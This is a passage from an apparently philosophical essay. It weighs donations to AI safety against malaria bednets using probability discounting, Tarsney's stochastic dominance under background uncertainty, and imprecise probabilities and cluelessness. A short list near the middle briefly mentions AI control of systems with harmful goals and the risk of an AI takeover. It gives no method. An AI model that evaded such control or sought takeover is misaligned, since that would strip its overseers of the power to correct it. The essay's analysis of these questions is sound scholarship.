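Tarsney's quantile discounting is designed for such differences. It ranks each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares the two rankings position by position. If one option does better in only a tiny share of positions, and the other does better in a large enough share, the donor chooses the other. In the benchmark comparison, AI safety does better in the 0.001% of positions between 0.099% and 0.1%, where it replaces a catastrophe with a good future. Bednets do better everywhere else. Because 0.001% is below Buffon's threshold, a donor using that threshold chooses bednets, however many lives are at stake.

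### Whether the remaining future is large enough

Ignoring very unlikely outcomes might also weaken the case for AI safety by excluding the largest futures. The estimate of 10¹⁸ lives depends on a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, which Buffon and Condorcet would both ignore. But the break-even stake is only 25 billion lives, so the case doesn't need a future that large.

Kosonen calculates that humanity would need an expected lifespan of 265 years to reach that number after the next 100 years, assuming 11 billion people who each live for 80 years. This corresponds to a constant extinction risk of about 0.38% a year. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe in the next century implies a lower risk, about 0.18% a year. Even at 0.38%, the next 2,000 years account for all but one of the 265 expected years. The chance of surviving that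 long is about 1 in 2,000, so applying Buffon's threshold removes almost none of the expected lifespan.

### Seat belts and cycle helmets

Greaves and MacAskill argue that acting on small probabilities is often sensible. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, yet nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet or seat belt. They think people's chances of affecting the far future can be well above one in a million.

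The online essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism* objects that these examples don't test fanaticism, because fastening a seat belt takes almost no effort, whereas a fanatic would sacrifice any amount for a large enough prize. Relative to the stakes, though, the sacrifices are similar. The donor in the benchmark comparison gives up 250,000 lives for a chance of saving 10¹⁴, or one for every 400 million at stake. A driver with 40 years left to live who spends three seconds fastening a seat belt gives up about the same proportion of that time.

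That makes the comparison a fair reply to someone who thinks the benchmark sacrifice is absurdly out of proportion to the prize. It doesn't support fanaticism in general, because our experience of driving isn't evidence about sacrifices that grow without limit.

It isn't clear that drivers are acting on a one-in-a-million chance either. The risk on a one-mile drive is about 1 in 500 million. Someone who thought this too small to matter could make 500 such drives without a seat belt, yet wear one for a single 500-mile drive. The essay suggests that people instead adopt a policy of wearing seat belts, because the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100.

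### Many donors, each below the threshold

Pooling money can change a discounter's choice, as it can for donors who are cautious about their own effect. If 100,000 donors have $10,000 each and ignore any chance below one in a million, they all choose bednets. A manager who pooled their money and used the same threshold would choose AI safety, because the full $1 billion has a chance of preventing a catastrophe that is ten times the threshold.

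*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen 2023) considers whether discounting tiny probabilities undermines longtermism. The version of the argument in Kosonen's thesis uses an asteroid to show what can go wrong when people consider only their own effect. The asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success and a small cost to use. If ten million operators each had an independent 1 in 2 million chance of success, there would be an over 99% chance that at least one would succeed. But operators who ignore chances below one in a million would all decide that trying isn't worth it, and the asteroid would almost certainly hit.

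Kosonen concludes that discounters should ask whether everyone's choices together have a large enough chance of making a difference. If they do this, AI safety counts again. If they refuse, their theory leads groups into avoidable disasters, which she thinks makes it implausible. She argues that discounting is no reason to reject longtermism in either case.

The argument is strong against someone with a threshold of one in a million, but weaker against someone with Buffon's higher threshold. For them, the effect of spending even $1 billion is too small to count, and the group would have to spend $10 billion. A critic could also accept occasional collective failure as a drawback of discounting, since every other position on tiny probabilities has drawbacks too.

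Several theories might explain why an individual should consider the group. Groups may have reasons to act that give their members reasons to do their part. Rule consequentialists follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and these plausibly include a rule of helping to prevent catastrophes. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about what will happen, so a donor's choice may count for more because it is evidence of what similar donors will do.

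However, it's hard to say whose choices should count. If donors consider only people on Earth, they and the inhabitants of other planets may each ignore a small chance of saving their own world, and so fail together. If donors consider everyone, what they should do may depend on strangers in distant galaxies, and they may never be able to ignore any small chance. A comment on *Some thoughts on fanaticism* adds that drivers have more control over their own future seat-belt use than donors have over humanity's strategy.

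Combining choices doesn't always make a small probability larger. If a million people pay the same mugger, the chance that he is honest stays the same, so the group can ignore it as easily as one person could. Gifts to AI safety are different if each one lowers the risk a little further, because their effects then add up, even though they all concern the same catastrophe.

The essay accepts collective evaluation, but its author would still stop funding AI safety at some point. If donors had already paid for all the good projects, someone with $4,000 might find nothing left to fund but a researcher whose work would lower the risk by 1 in 10²⁰. With 10²⁴ lives at stake, funding that researcher would save 10,000 lives in expectation, compared with one from buying bednets, but the author would ignore so small a chance and buy the bednets.

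### How finely to divide the possibilities

Whether a probability falls below a threshold can depend on how one divides up the possible outcomes. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above Buffon's threshold. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of a catastrophe in any given year is 1 in 100,000, which is below it. Someone who treats a catastrophe in each year as a separate outcome would therefore ignore all of them, and with them the whole risk.

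One solution is to treat outcomes as different only if one is better than another. But extinction on a Tuesday is slightly worse than extinction a day later, so the two would still count as different outcomes. Kosonen notes that one could then ignore extinction even if it were very likely. States cause the same difficulty. The three states used above were convenient, but a donor who separated catastrophes by how bad they were might ignore a high overall chance of preventing one.

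Tail discounting avoids the problem because dividing outcomes more finely doesn't change their order. Donors who want to ignore improbable outcomes need another way to group them. Pietro Cibinel's 2023 dilemma for discounters starts from lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but none seems safe to ignore. Discounters have to distinguish these lotteries from the mugger's offer.

*Some thoughts on fanaticism* proposes adding together the probabilities of outcomes with similar values before deciding whether to ignore them. Suppose a donor ignores probabilities below one in a million, and a gamble offers a 1 in 1.5 million chance of ten million units of value and an equal chance of nine million. The two prizes are similar in value, so their combined probability of 1 in 750,000 is high enough to count. If the smaller prize were only one unit, the probabilities would not be added and the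 donor would ignore both prizes. Adding them in that case would let a nearly worthless prize bring a negligible chance of an enormous one back into the calculation.

The essay also recommends reducing the weight of probabilities smoothly as they approach the threshold, so that a slight change in probability never makes a large difference. These repairs help in ordinary cases, but the donor must choose how similar two values must be to be grouped and how quickly the weights should fall. The essay acknowledges that they fail for a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times larger than the last. No two prizes are similar enough to group, and each is too unlikely to count, so the donor ignores every possible result.

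### Rejecting an option that is never worse

Someone who ignores improbable outcomes treats a small chance of saving a life for free the same as no chance. They can fix this by using the ignored outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen shows that a similar problem remains. In this version of her example, the numbers are lives saved and the threshold for ignoring an outcome is 3%.

| | 49% chance | 1% chance | 1% chance | 49% chance |
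|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Option B | 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

B is at least as good as A in every column and better in one. But the chance of saving 100 lives is below 3% under both options, so the donor ignores it. Scaling up the remaining probabilities gives A a score of 5.05 and B a score of 5. There is no tie to break, so the donor chooses A. B scores lower because it saves more lives in the second column, which leads the donor to ignore that column when scoring B.

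Monton would add a separate rule against choosing options that are worse in this way. Kosonen considers such a rule ad hoc, though some people may accept it anyway. Tail discounting doesn't need the extra rule, because removing 3% from each end of both options leaves them tied at about 5.1, and the tiebreaker then selects B.

### Splitting the money

Ignoring improbable states gives the right answer in that example but can lead to circular preferences among three options. Kosonen's example involves AI safety and also works with the benchmark figures. Suppose a donor ignores any difference in probability smaller than 1 in 100,000.

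| Use of $1 billion | Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Lives saved by bednets |
|---|---|---|
| All on AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | 0 |
| Half on each | 1 in 200,000 | 125,000 |
| All on bednets | 0 | 250,000 |

The donor prefers spending everything on AI safety to spending everything on bednets, because the cut in risk is just large enough to count. They prefer spending everything on bednets to splitting the money, because a cut of 1 in 200,000 is too small. But they also prefer splitting the money to spending it all on AI safety, because the two cuts differ by only 1 in 200,000 and splitting saves 125,000 lives for certain.

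If the donor instead considers all three options at once, they divide the chance of preventing the catastrophe into two states of 1 in 200,000 each. They ignore both and choose bednets. The option to split the money therefore makes them switch from AI safety to bednets, even though they don't take it.

Quantile discounting leads to the same circle if the donor uses expected value whenever a difference is large enough to count. This circle has three steps at any threshold, unlike the very long ones in Tarsney's proof, because a donor can always split a cut that is barely large enough to count into two halves that are each too small to count.

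### Paying to give up a choice

Tail discounting avoids these circles, but someone who uses it can still lose money for nothing. In a case adapted from Kosonen, Ada ignores the worst 1% and best 1% of possible results. Her ticket has a 98% chance of paying $1. In the other 2% of cases, it gives her an even chance of winning $1 or losing $1 million, but she can walk away with nothing before she learns the result.

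Ada knows that she would walk away, so the ticket gives her a 98% chance of $1 and otherwise nothing. If she couldn't walk away, it would give her a 99% chance of $1, and the 1% chance of losing $1 million would fall in the tail she ignores. She therefore prefers not to have the choice and will pay a small fee to remove it, even though she could get the same gamble for free by deciding to stay in.

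She could save the fee by resolving in advance not to walk away and sticking to that. Kosonen finds this unacceptable, because Ada might then have to accept an even chance of losing $1 million when she could leave with nothing. The same holds however large the loss. A defender can say that a good plan sometimes requires choices that would be foolish on their own, but this plan looks good to Ada only because her rule ignores the loss.

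The fanatic makes bad trades between two St. Petersburg games only if the prizes have no upper limit, whereas Ada's case requires just a few dollar amounts and a 2% chance.

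## Adding uncertainty about everything the choice does not affect

A donor choosing between AI safety and bednets doesn't know how much good and bad the rest of the world contains. Nobody knows, for example, how well the animals of the past lived or whether there is life in other galaxies. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that this uncertainty matters to the decision even though the choice can't change any of these things. Once the donor takes the uncertainty into account, many rules that differ from expected value in theory have to agree with expected value in practice.

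### What stochastic dominance requires

One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Tarsney's example is two tickets for the toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. Each pays nothing otherwise.

| | Chance of at least $0 | Chance of at least $1 | Chance of at least $2 |
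|---|---|---|---|
| Heads ticket | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Tails ticket | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, even though the Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. Someone who prefers the Heads ticket can't name any amount for which it is more likely than the Tails ticket to pay at least that much.

This requirement is much weaker than maximising expected value. A donor can meet it without preferring a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten, because the second option is more likely to save somebody. Hardly any decision theorist rejects the requirement, because it is so weak. Buchak's rule, tail discounting with a tiebreaker, and bounded utility when the limit applies to the whole world all never select a dominated option.

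### How the same uncertainty can rank two options

Suppose we can either do nothing or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. Neither option dominates the other, because the gamble is more likely to save two lives and doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death.

Suppose the donor is also unsure how much value the rest of the world contains, measured in lives, with a negative total if it is bad on balance. To keep the numbers small, assume that zero is the most likely total and that each other total is 10% less likely than the one a life closer to zero. The table adds this uncertainty to both options.

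| Total value | Chance of at least this much: do nothing | Chance of at least this much: gamble |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 94.2% | 94.5% |
| −10 | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 52.6% | 54.5% |
| 10 | 18.4% | 19.6% |
| 20 | 6.4% | 6.8% |

The gamble now has the better chance of reaching at least any given total, including totals between and beyond those in the table. For example, success raises the total to at least −10 when it would otherwise have been −11 or −12, while failure lowers it below −10 when it would otherwise have been exactly −10. A total of −11 is 90% as likely as −10, and −12 is 81% as likely, so the gamble raises the total to −10 or above more often than it lowers it below −10.

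The gamble dominates only if the background uncertainty is wide enough. If the probability halved with each further life, −11 and −12 together would be only 75% as likely as −10, and the gamble would no longer dominate.

### Tarsney's two theorems

Tarsney proves that if one option has higher expected value than another, enough background uncertainty will make the first dominant. The amount needed depends on how quickly the background probabilities change. The gamble above gains twice as much in expectation as it loses, and its best and worst results are three lives apart. It is sure to dominate if the background probabilities change by less than a factor of two across any span of three lives. Stretching the background distribution over a wider range makes these probabilities change more slowly, so even a small advantage in expected value is eventually enough.

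His other theorem is that, for any fixed background, a long shot can't dominate a sure benefit if its probability of success is low enough, however large the prize. Suppose a donor is 95% sure that the background total is within 500 lives of its average. An option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. It beats doing nothing in expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it dominates above about 25.2%. If it might save 2,000 people instead, the threshold for expected value falls to 0.025%, but the threshold for dominance is about 0.3%, 12 times as high.

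The reason is that a chance p of any prize, even an infinite one, raises the probability of reaching a given level by at most p. A sure benefit raises the probability of reaching a level near the middle of the background by roughly the size of the benefit divided by the background's spread. Tarsney measures the spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the prize is much larger than the spread, the long shot dominates when, approximately,

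probability of success > sure benefit ÷ spread of the background

### Applying the test to the benchmark comparison

In the benchmark comparison, the AI option dominates if the spread exceeds 25 billion lives. This number equals the break-even stake, but here it measures the donor's uncertainty about the rest of the world. It is the same for a $10,000 gift.

If surviving gives humanity only a 1% chance of an astronomical future, the relevant probability falls to 1 in 10 million and the spread must exceed 2.5 trillion lives. (For a background whose tails fall off exponentially, the exact figures are about 40% higher.)

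If the background uncertainty is wide enough, several earlier results change. A donor whose utility has upper and lower limits must choose AI safety, however narrow those limits are, because the lives saved by bednets will almost certainly fall on a flat part of the utility curve. Quantile discounting, which favoured bednets, now favours AI safety, because AI safety does better at every quantile once the background is included.

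Donors who are cautious about their own effect can still choose bednets if they subtract what would have happened anyway, which removes the background from the calculation. But they then have to defend choosing an option that is less likely than the alternative to reach any given level of total value.

### Past people, past animals and $3,500

In 2018 Tarsney thought it safe to assume a spread of at least a billion lives, and suspected that the true figure was much larger. A billion is too small for the benchmark comparison. He later estimated the spread from the history of life on Earth. Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and uncertainty about their number and welfare amounts to billions of lives. Animals add far more uncertainty, because estimates of how many vertebrates are alive today differ by several powers of ten, and nobody knows whether their lives have been good or bad on average.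 Tarsney counts a vertebrate as at least one ten-thousandth of a person and gets a spread of about 10¹⁴ lives, which he considers fairly conservative.

In his worked example, a donor has $3,500, enough to save one life through the best public health programmes. At a spread of 10¹⁴, the money would need a better than 1 in 10¹⁴ chance of securing an astronomical future. The next table applies the test to four estimates of what money achieves, each combined with a 1% chance that survival leads to such a future.

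| Estimate | Cut in risk from $3,500 | Spread needed (lives) |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: $100 billion removes one percentage point | 1 in 2.9 billion | 290 billion |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 1 in 29 billion | 2.9 trillion |
| Biosecurity: $250 billion averts 1% of a 0.1% risk | 1 in 7 trillion | 7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Tarsney's count of working hours | 1 in 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Tarsney's example uses Todd's estimate and the biosecurity estimate, which fall on opposite sides of the threshold. He still expects a careful analysis to favour reducing existential risk, because even 1% confidence in a figure as optimistic as Todd's raises the average probability above the threshold.

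Uncertainty about how much animals count weakens the argument, however. If a vertebrate counts for only a millionth of a person, the spread shrinks to 10¹² lives. That is enough for the benchmark comparison if preventing the catastrophe guarantees a vast future, but not if it gives only a 1% chance of one. If animals don't count at all, the spread may be only a billion. Even a small credence in this view can matter, because it concentrates some of the probability in a narrow range, where saving 250,000 lives makes more difference. On these figures, a credence of about 2% is enough to stop the AI option from dominating.

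If other galaxies contain conscious life, its welfare could add more background uncertainty than the welfare of every animal that has lived on Earth. The observable universe contains between 200 billion and a few trillion galaxies, and the whole universe is larger, with no known upper limit. A donor who is nearly certain that we are alone can't rely on this extra uncertainty.

### Thin tails and very heavy ones

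Dominance requires an advantage at every level of value, including the most extreme totals. The background probabilities therefore must not fall off too steeply, and in practice their tails must be at least as heavy as an exponential distribution's. With thinner tails, a donor would have to become ever more confident in distinguishing one enormous total from the next, and Tarsney points out that nobody has evidence for such distinctions. He adds that giving any credence to a heavy-tailed distribution makes the donor's overall distribution heavy-tailed, because the heavy-tailed one contributes almost all the probability of sufficiently extreme totals.

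These are good arguments, but the choice may not depend much on them. If the background followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10¹⁴ lives, the AI option in the benchmark comparison would lose its advantage only at totals about 3,000 standard deviations from the average. Dominance would strictly fail, but a donor could hardly justify buying bednets by pointing to such improbable totals.

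Tails can also be so heavy that expected value is undefined. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that the evidence plausibly supports such a distribution for the value of humanity's future. Someone who relied on expected value alone would then have to say that no real option is better than any other. Dominance can still rank options in such cases. When Tarsney repeats his two examples with a background that has no defined average, the thresholds rise only from 25.2% to 26% and from 0.3% to about 0.95%.

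### Additive value and an independent background

Tarsney's argument also assumes that value is impartial and additive, so the value of the world is the sum of the value in every life, wherever and whenever that life occurs. Anyone who thinks that average well-being matters instead, or that lives in distant places don't simply add to lives here, can reject the argument on that ground. Having a bounded utility function isn't a reason to reject this assumption, because the function applies to the total after the lives have been added up. In an infinite universe, ordinary addition may give both options the same infinite total. Tarsney assumes that some theory can still compare infinite worlds, but he doesn't supply one.

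The background must also be independent of the donor's choice and of whether that choice succeeds. Humanity's own future therefore can't be part of it. Other civilisations might not qualify either. If they also build AI, the conditions that make a catastrophe likely here could make one likely there, so the value of the rest of the universe would be linked to whether the donor's money makes a difference. That link wouldn't necessarily prevent dominance, but the theorems would no longer guarantee it. (They also assume precise probabilities.)

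### Futures worse than extinction

Dominance is harder to achieve when a donation might lead to something worse than the catastrophe it prevents. For instance, a donation to Pettigrew's Happy Future Fund slightly raises the chance of a miserable future worth −10¹⁹ years of extraordinarily pleasurable life. Background uncertainty much narrower than that can't make the donation dominant. If the background has a spread of 10¹⁴ lives, a total near −10¹⁹ would almost certainly come from the miserable future, which the donation makes more likely.

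The gift would dominate only if the spread were on the order of 10¹⁸ of Pettigrew's units, which is more than a hundred times Tarsney's estimate even if an ordinary life counts as 80 units. Cautious donors can therefore accept Tarsney's argument and still decline to support the Happy Future Fund. His argument is stronger for work that replaces a miserable future with a happy one, and such work dominates doing nothing whatever the background uncertainty.

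### Whether dominance is the whole of rationality

In 2018 Tarsney proposed that an option is rational whenever no alternative dominates it, which is a stronger claim than the benchmark comparison needs. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls the proposal absurd and treats dominance as a backup for cases in which expected values fail. The objection is reasonable, because the proposal would allow a donor with no background uncertainty to turn down a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives for a 51% chance of saving ten. But the objection does not refute the narrower claim that dominated options should be rejected. Someone can reject those options and use another rule to choose among the rest, as Tarsney's later permissivism allows.

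Wilkinson's Indus Valley example raises a more troubling objection, which is that research into the lives of ancient fish could mean a donor no longer has to choose AI safety. A defender of dominance has to accept this oddity and say that only the probabilities of the final totals matter. That position is reasonable, but it makes the argument more controversial than the example of the two coin tickets suggests.

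### Why the argument doesn't require extreme precautions

Tarsney notes that anyone might, at any moment, be carrying, without symptoms, a new pathogen capable of ending humanity. Should people therefore give up restaurants and concerts and wear full protective equipment to work?

Suppose taking these precautions is as bad for someone as losing a hundredth of a life, and has a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of preventing extinction. If 10³⁰ future lives are at stake, the precautions save ten billion lives in expectation, so a person who maximises expected value must take them. With a background spread of 10¹⁴ lives, however, dominance requires them only if the chance is above about 1 in 10¹⁶. A larger future doesn't change that threshold, so a person who rejects fanaticism may skip the precautions and go to the concert.

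The AI option does better because it reduces risk more for each life given up. Even if survival has only a 1% chance of leading to an astronomical future, the AI option adds a 4 in 10¹³ chance of securing one per life given up, about 40 times what dominance requires at this spread. The personal precautions add a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance per life given up.

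## Using a range of probabilities in place of one

Tarsney's theorems and all the other rules discussed so far assume precise probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill think spending $1 billion cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, while Tarsney's count of working hours gives 1 in 50 billion. Someone who fears that the money could backfire might put the figure below zero. A donor who can't say which of these figures the evidence supports may doubt that it supports any single number.

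Imprecise probabilities represent such a donor's beliefs with the set of all probability functions that the donor can't rule out. Each function gives every possibility a definite probability. The donor considers one thing more likely than another only if every function gives it a higher probability.

### How a set differs from an uncertain estimate

Suppose a donor thinks that $1 billion either cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 or raises it by 1 in a million, with equal probability. On average, the money cuts the risk by about 1 in 220,000. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, that saves 450 million lives, 1,800 times as many as bednets would. Bednets would save more lives on average only if the donor were at least 91% confident that the money raises the risk.

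A donor whose set contains both figures has no weights for averaging them. The donor doesn't consider the two equally likely, or assume that more thought would reveal the right weights.

Anthony DiGiovanni's essay *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) gives the example of a campaign to pause AI development. A pause could give safety research and political institutions time to catch up. But it could come too early, when existing systems are too different from the dangerous ones for safety research to make much progress. It could also hold back only the more careful developers. Someone might study these arguments at length and still be unable to say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk.

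This state of mind differs from thinking that the odds are exactly even, because a little new evidence doesn't settle the matter. In the essay's example, the number of signatures on an open letter in favour of a pause rises from nearly 34,000 to 40,000. Someone who thought the odds were exactly even, and who took signatures as some evidence, would now favour the pause. Someone with a set of probability functions would adjust each one slightly, but some would probably still imply that a pause does harm.

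DiGiovanni argues that a set is less arbitrary than one precise figure, even though its limits are vague and can look arbitrary themselves. When the future is vast, the set's most important feature is whether it extends below zero.

### Two versions of the benchmark comparison

Maximality rules out an option only if some alternative has higher expected value under every probability function in the set. A donor may therefore choose either of two options if each has higher expected value than the other under some function in the set.

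The table shows how many lives $1 billion spent on AI safety saves in expectation, using two ranges for its effect on the risk. In the helpful range, the money cuts the risk by between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. In the mixed range, the effect lies anywhere from raising the risk by 1 in a million to cutting it by 1 in 100,000. Spending the money on bednets saves 250,000 lives in every case.

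| Range | 10¹⁴ lives at stake | 10¹⁸ lives at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 100,000 to 1 billion | 1 billion to 10 trillion |
| Mixed | −100 million to 1 billion | −1 trillion to 10 trillion |

In the helpful range, the probability functions rank the two options differently if 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, because the lowest estimate for AI safety is below the 250,000 lives that bednets would save. If 10¹⁸ lives are at stake, even the lowest estimate is 4,000 times the figure for bednets, so maximality requires the donor to choose AI safety. The verdict changes at 250 trillion lives, where cutting the risk by 1 in a billion saves as many expected lives as bednets.

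In the mixed range, neither option is better at either stake, and a larger future only makes the best and worst estimates more extreme. If fewer than 25 billion lives are at stake, bednets are better on every function. Above that number, maximality permits both options, and no future is large enough to make AI safety required.

Astronomical stakes can therefore make up for a small probability of success, but they can't remove doubt about whether the work helps or harms. Similarly, when donors applied Buchak's rule to the difference they themselves make, a larger future didn't strengthen the case for giving once the chance of harm passed a certain threshold. Under maximality, the work isn't required if it does harm in expectation on even one probability function in the range.

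### Why AI safety work might do harm

A donor should accept the mixed range only if there are specific reasons to fear harm. DiGiovanni's essay collects several from other writers:

- Some research helps developers build more capable systems as well as safer ones. If safety depends on steps that researchers can only take one after another, this research could raise the risk by leaving less time for them, even if it advances safety more than capabilities.
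- AI control, which aims to keep systems in check even if they have harmful goals, could speed up the race between developers more than it helps with alignment.
- Public tests of AI capabilities may help companies improve their models more than they help safety policy.
- Preventing a takeover by AI could leave room for a takeover by people, which might be worse.
- Even if the future is good on average, it may be bad in the cases where someone's intervention was needed to prevent a catastrophe.

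The last two points apply even if safety work succeeds. A project could reduce the chance of an AI takeover as planned and still make things worse, as with Pettigrew's Happy Future Fund.

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) develops the worry about the future's value. It cites research by Philip Tetlock in which experts' political and economic forecasts did little better than chance when they looked more than about five years ahead. The International Monetary Fund's main economic forecasts cover only two years. But the case for preventing extinction usually assumes that lives will be good on average for millions of years or more.

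The paper considers what follows if people know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad. It assigns equal probability to both, so the future's expected value is zero and preventing extinction matters only for the people who would die in the catastrophe. In the benchmark comparison, cutting the risk by 1 in 100,000 would then save about 80,000 of the eight billion people alive today, fewer than bednets would. If we instead use a set of probability functions, and some make the future good on average while others make it bad, maximality permits both options.

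These arguments show how safety work could backfire, but not how often it does. Poor forecasting of elections and growth is only indirect evidence about the distant future, because future people will presumably try to make their lives go well. The arguments justify taking harm seriously, but whether they justify a set that extends below zero depends on how much evidence a donor needs before ruling harm out.

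### Simple and complex cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves explains why some doubts about distant effects matter to a decision and others don't. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which children they conceive. Everything those children and their descendants do is a consequence of the help. These effects will almost certainly be far larger than the benefit to the woman. There is no reason to expect the good and bad ones to cancel out, because the sum of many independent random steps tends to move further from zero as their number grows.

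But for every story in which helping her leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. We should give the two possibilities equal probability, so they make no difference to the expected value of helping. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

In complex cluelessness, we have reasons to expect one option's distant effects to be better and different reasons to expect the other's to be better, but it is unclear how to weigh them. The effects of AI safety work fit this description. The argument that it speeds up a race isn't symmetric with the argument that it prevents accidents, so we have no reason to treat them as equally strong.

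Greaves suggests that imprecise probabilities may explain why such choices feel so uncomfortable. On the account she finds most promising, it is indeterminate whether either option is permissible. Maximality permits both, which seems to make the choice no harder than picking between two identical objects. She notes that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, yet most people make such choices without being paralysed. The feeling of cluelessness may therefore have some other source, though getting used to a difficult choice doesn't show which option is better.

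### Mogensen's two charities

The same doubt applies to donations for bednets. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets, and GiveWell estimated in 2018 that it saved a young child's life for just under $4,500. The Against Malaria Foundation would seem to be the easy choice for someone who wants to do as much good as possible.

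Mogensen argues that the choice isn't easy once we count indirect effects. Saving children may increase the population, or reduce it by leading parents to have fewer children, and studies of how child mortality affects population growth disagree. A larger population could damage the environment but also speed up innovation. Any of these changes might affect the risk of extinction.

With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, spending $1 billion on bednets would do as much harm as good if it raised the risk of extinction by only 1 in 400 million. Mogensen thinks the evidence is so ambiguous that a reasonable set of probability functions will include at least one on which granting wishes has higher expected value than buying bednets. Maximality then permits giving to either charity.

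There is no accepted theory of how imprecise a person's probabilities should be, so he can't prove that the set must be so wide and relies on intuition instead. He is inclined to think that the usual rankings of charities are right, and he claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out.

His argument weakens the case for bednets without restoring the case for AI safety. He is also sceptical that maximality would require work on the long-term future, because there is so little evidence that such work achieves its aims. In the helpful range with 10¹⁸ lives at stake, AI safety did better than bednets because bednets had no effect on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose instead that, on one function, AI safety cuts that risk by 1 in a billion and bednets cut it by 1 in 500 million, perhaps because healthier societies govern technology better. Bednets do better on that function, so maximality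 no longer requires the donor to choose AI safety.

A longtermist can reasonably reply that money spent on reducing a risk should reduce it more than money spent on malaria would. This is a good reason to exclude that function, but it doesn't answer the worry that money spent on reducing the risk might increase it.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

So far the donor has been able to list the relevant considerations, but DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that people can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. He thinks that an estimate of an action's total consequences should allow for these futures, but that the resulting estimate is too indeterminate to show that one strategy is better than another.

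Greaves and MacAskill use the example of longtermists in the Middle Ages to illustrate the problem. They might not have considered the benefits of science and might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force. People today could be overlooking something equally important.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that a donor can add a catch-all possibility to the calculation to cover everything the donor hasn't thought of. Spelling out what it contains might change the expected values, but so might any new information, and people still have to act on what they know. Greaves and MacAskill consider their own figures reasonable even after allowing for such gaps.

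A catch-all still needs a probability and a value, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that overlooked effects of spending $1 billion on AI safety raise the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. That would cancel a cut of 1 in 100,000. Setting the average effect of the catch-all to zero avoids this result, but only by assuming that unknown benefits and harms balance. Past experience could provide some guidance, but few past attempts to influence the distant future have known final results.

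If the argument succeeds, it applies to bednets as much as to AI safety, so it can't show that bednets are better. It may also rule out judgements that are justified. *The Train to Arbitraryland*, an essay responding to DiGiovanni, points out that there is no clear line between understanding a choice well enough to trust a best guess and understanding it too poorly. Someone who knew that pressing a button would have catastrophic consequences overall would be justified in not pressing it, so unawareness doesn't always prevent a judgement. But no one knows the overall effects of an AI safety grant with that certainty.

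### Whether a reasonable set includes such pessimism

Greaves and MacAskill don't take a position on whether probabilities should be imprecise. They argue that, even if probabilities should be imprecise, no reasonable set of probability functions includes one on which $100 spent on AI safety saves only 0.001 lives. They admit that this is less clear than their claim that adopting that figure as a single estimate would be unreasonable.

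Excluding that figure isn't enough to make AI safety the required choice. With 10¹⁴ lives at stake, the lowest estimate in the helpful range is 0.01 lives saved per $100. That is ten times the figure they exclude, but still less than the 0.025 lives that bednets save for the same money. Greaves and MacAskill's reply works only if every reasonable function puts AI safety above 0.025.

For the mixed range, they would also need to rule out harm. They think it too pessimistic to insist that safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. But a donor who uses a set of probabilities only declines to rule this out, a weaker position that is harder to refute.

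Another reply is that one credible model with high stakes is enough to make the expected stakes high, even if the donor gives that model only a 1% chance. This works well when the other models have an average effect of exactly zero, but a donor who is clueless about those models and uses a set of probabilities doesn't give them an average of zero. Suppose the donor is 1% confident that $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000 and otherwise accepts the whole mixed range. The most pessimistic estimate is that the money raises the risk by about 1 in 1.1 million, so the estimates still differ on whether the money raises or lowers the risk. To make every estimate positive, the donor would need more than about 9% confidence in the high-stakes model. If the possible harm were as large as the possible benefit, they would need more than 50%.

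A longtermist might well have that much confidence. The argument for ruling high stakes in is therefore useful against someone who merely thinks that safety work will probably achieve nothing. But to answer someone who fears that the work will backfire, the longtermist also needs evidence that the hopeful model is fairly likely to be right.

### An argument against incomplete rankings

Maximality leaves gaps in a donor's ranking of options, as Tarsney's permissivism does. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024), later retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, gives a reason to distrust such gaps in rankings of outcomes.

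Suppose a life as an artist and a life as a banker are incomparable, and slightly higher pay for the artist wouldn't change this. A fair coin toss decides the lives of two people.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | Artist | Banker |
| Lottery 1, second person | Banker | Artist |
| Lottery 2, first person | Better-paid artist | Banker |
| Lottery 2, second person | Better-paid artist | Banker |

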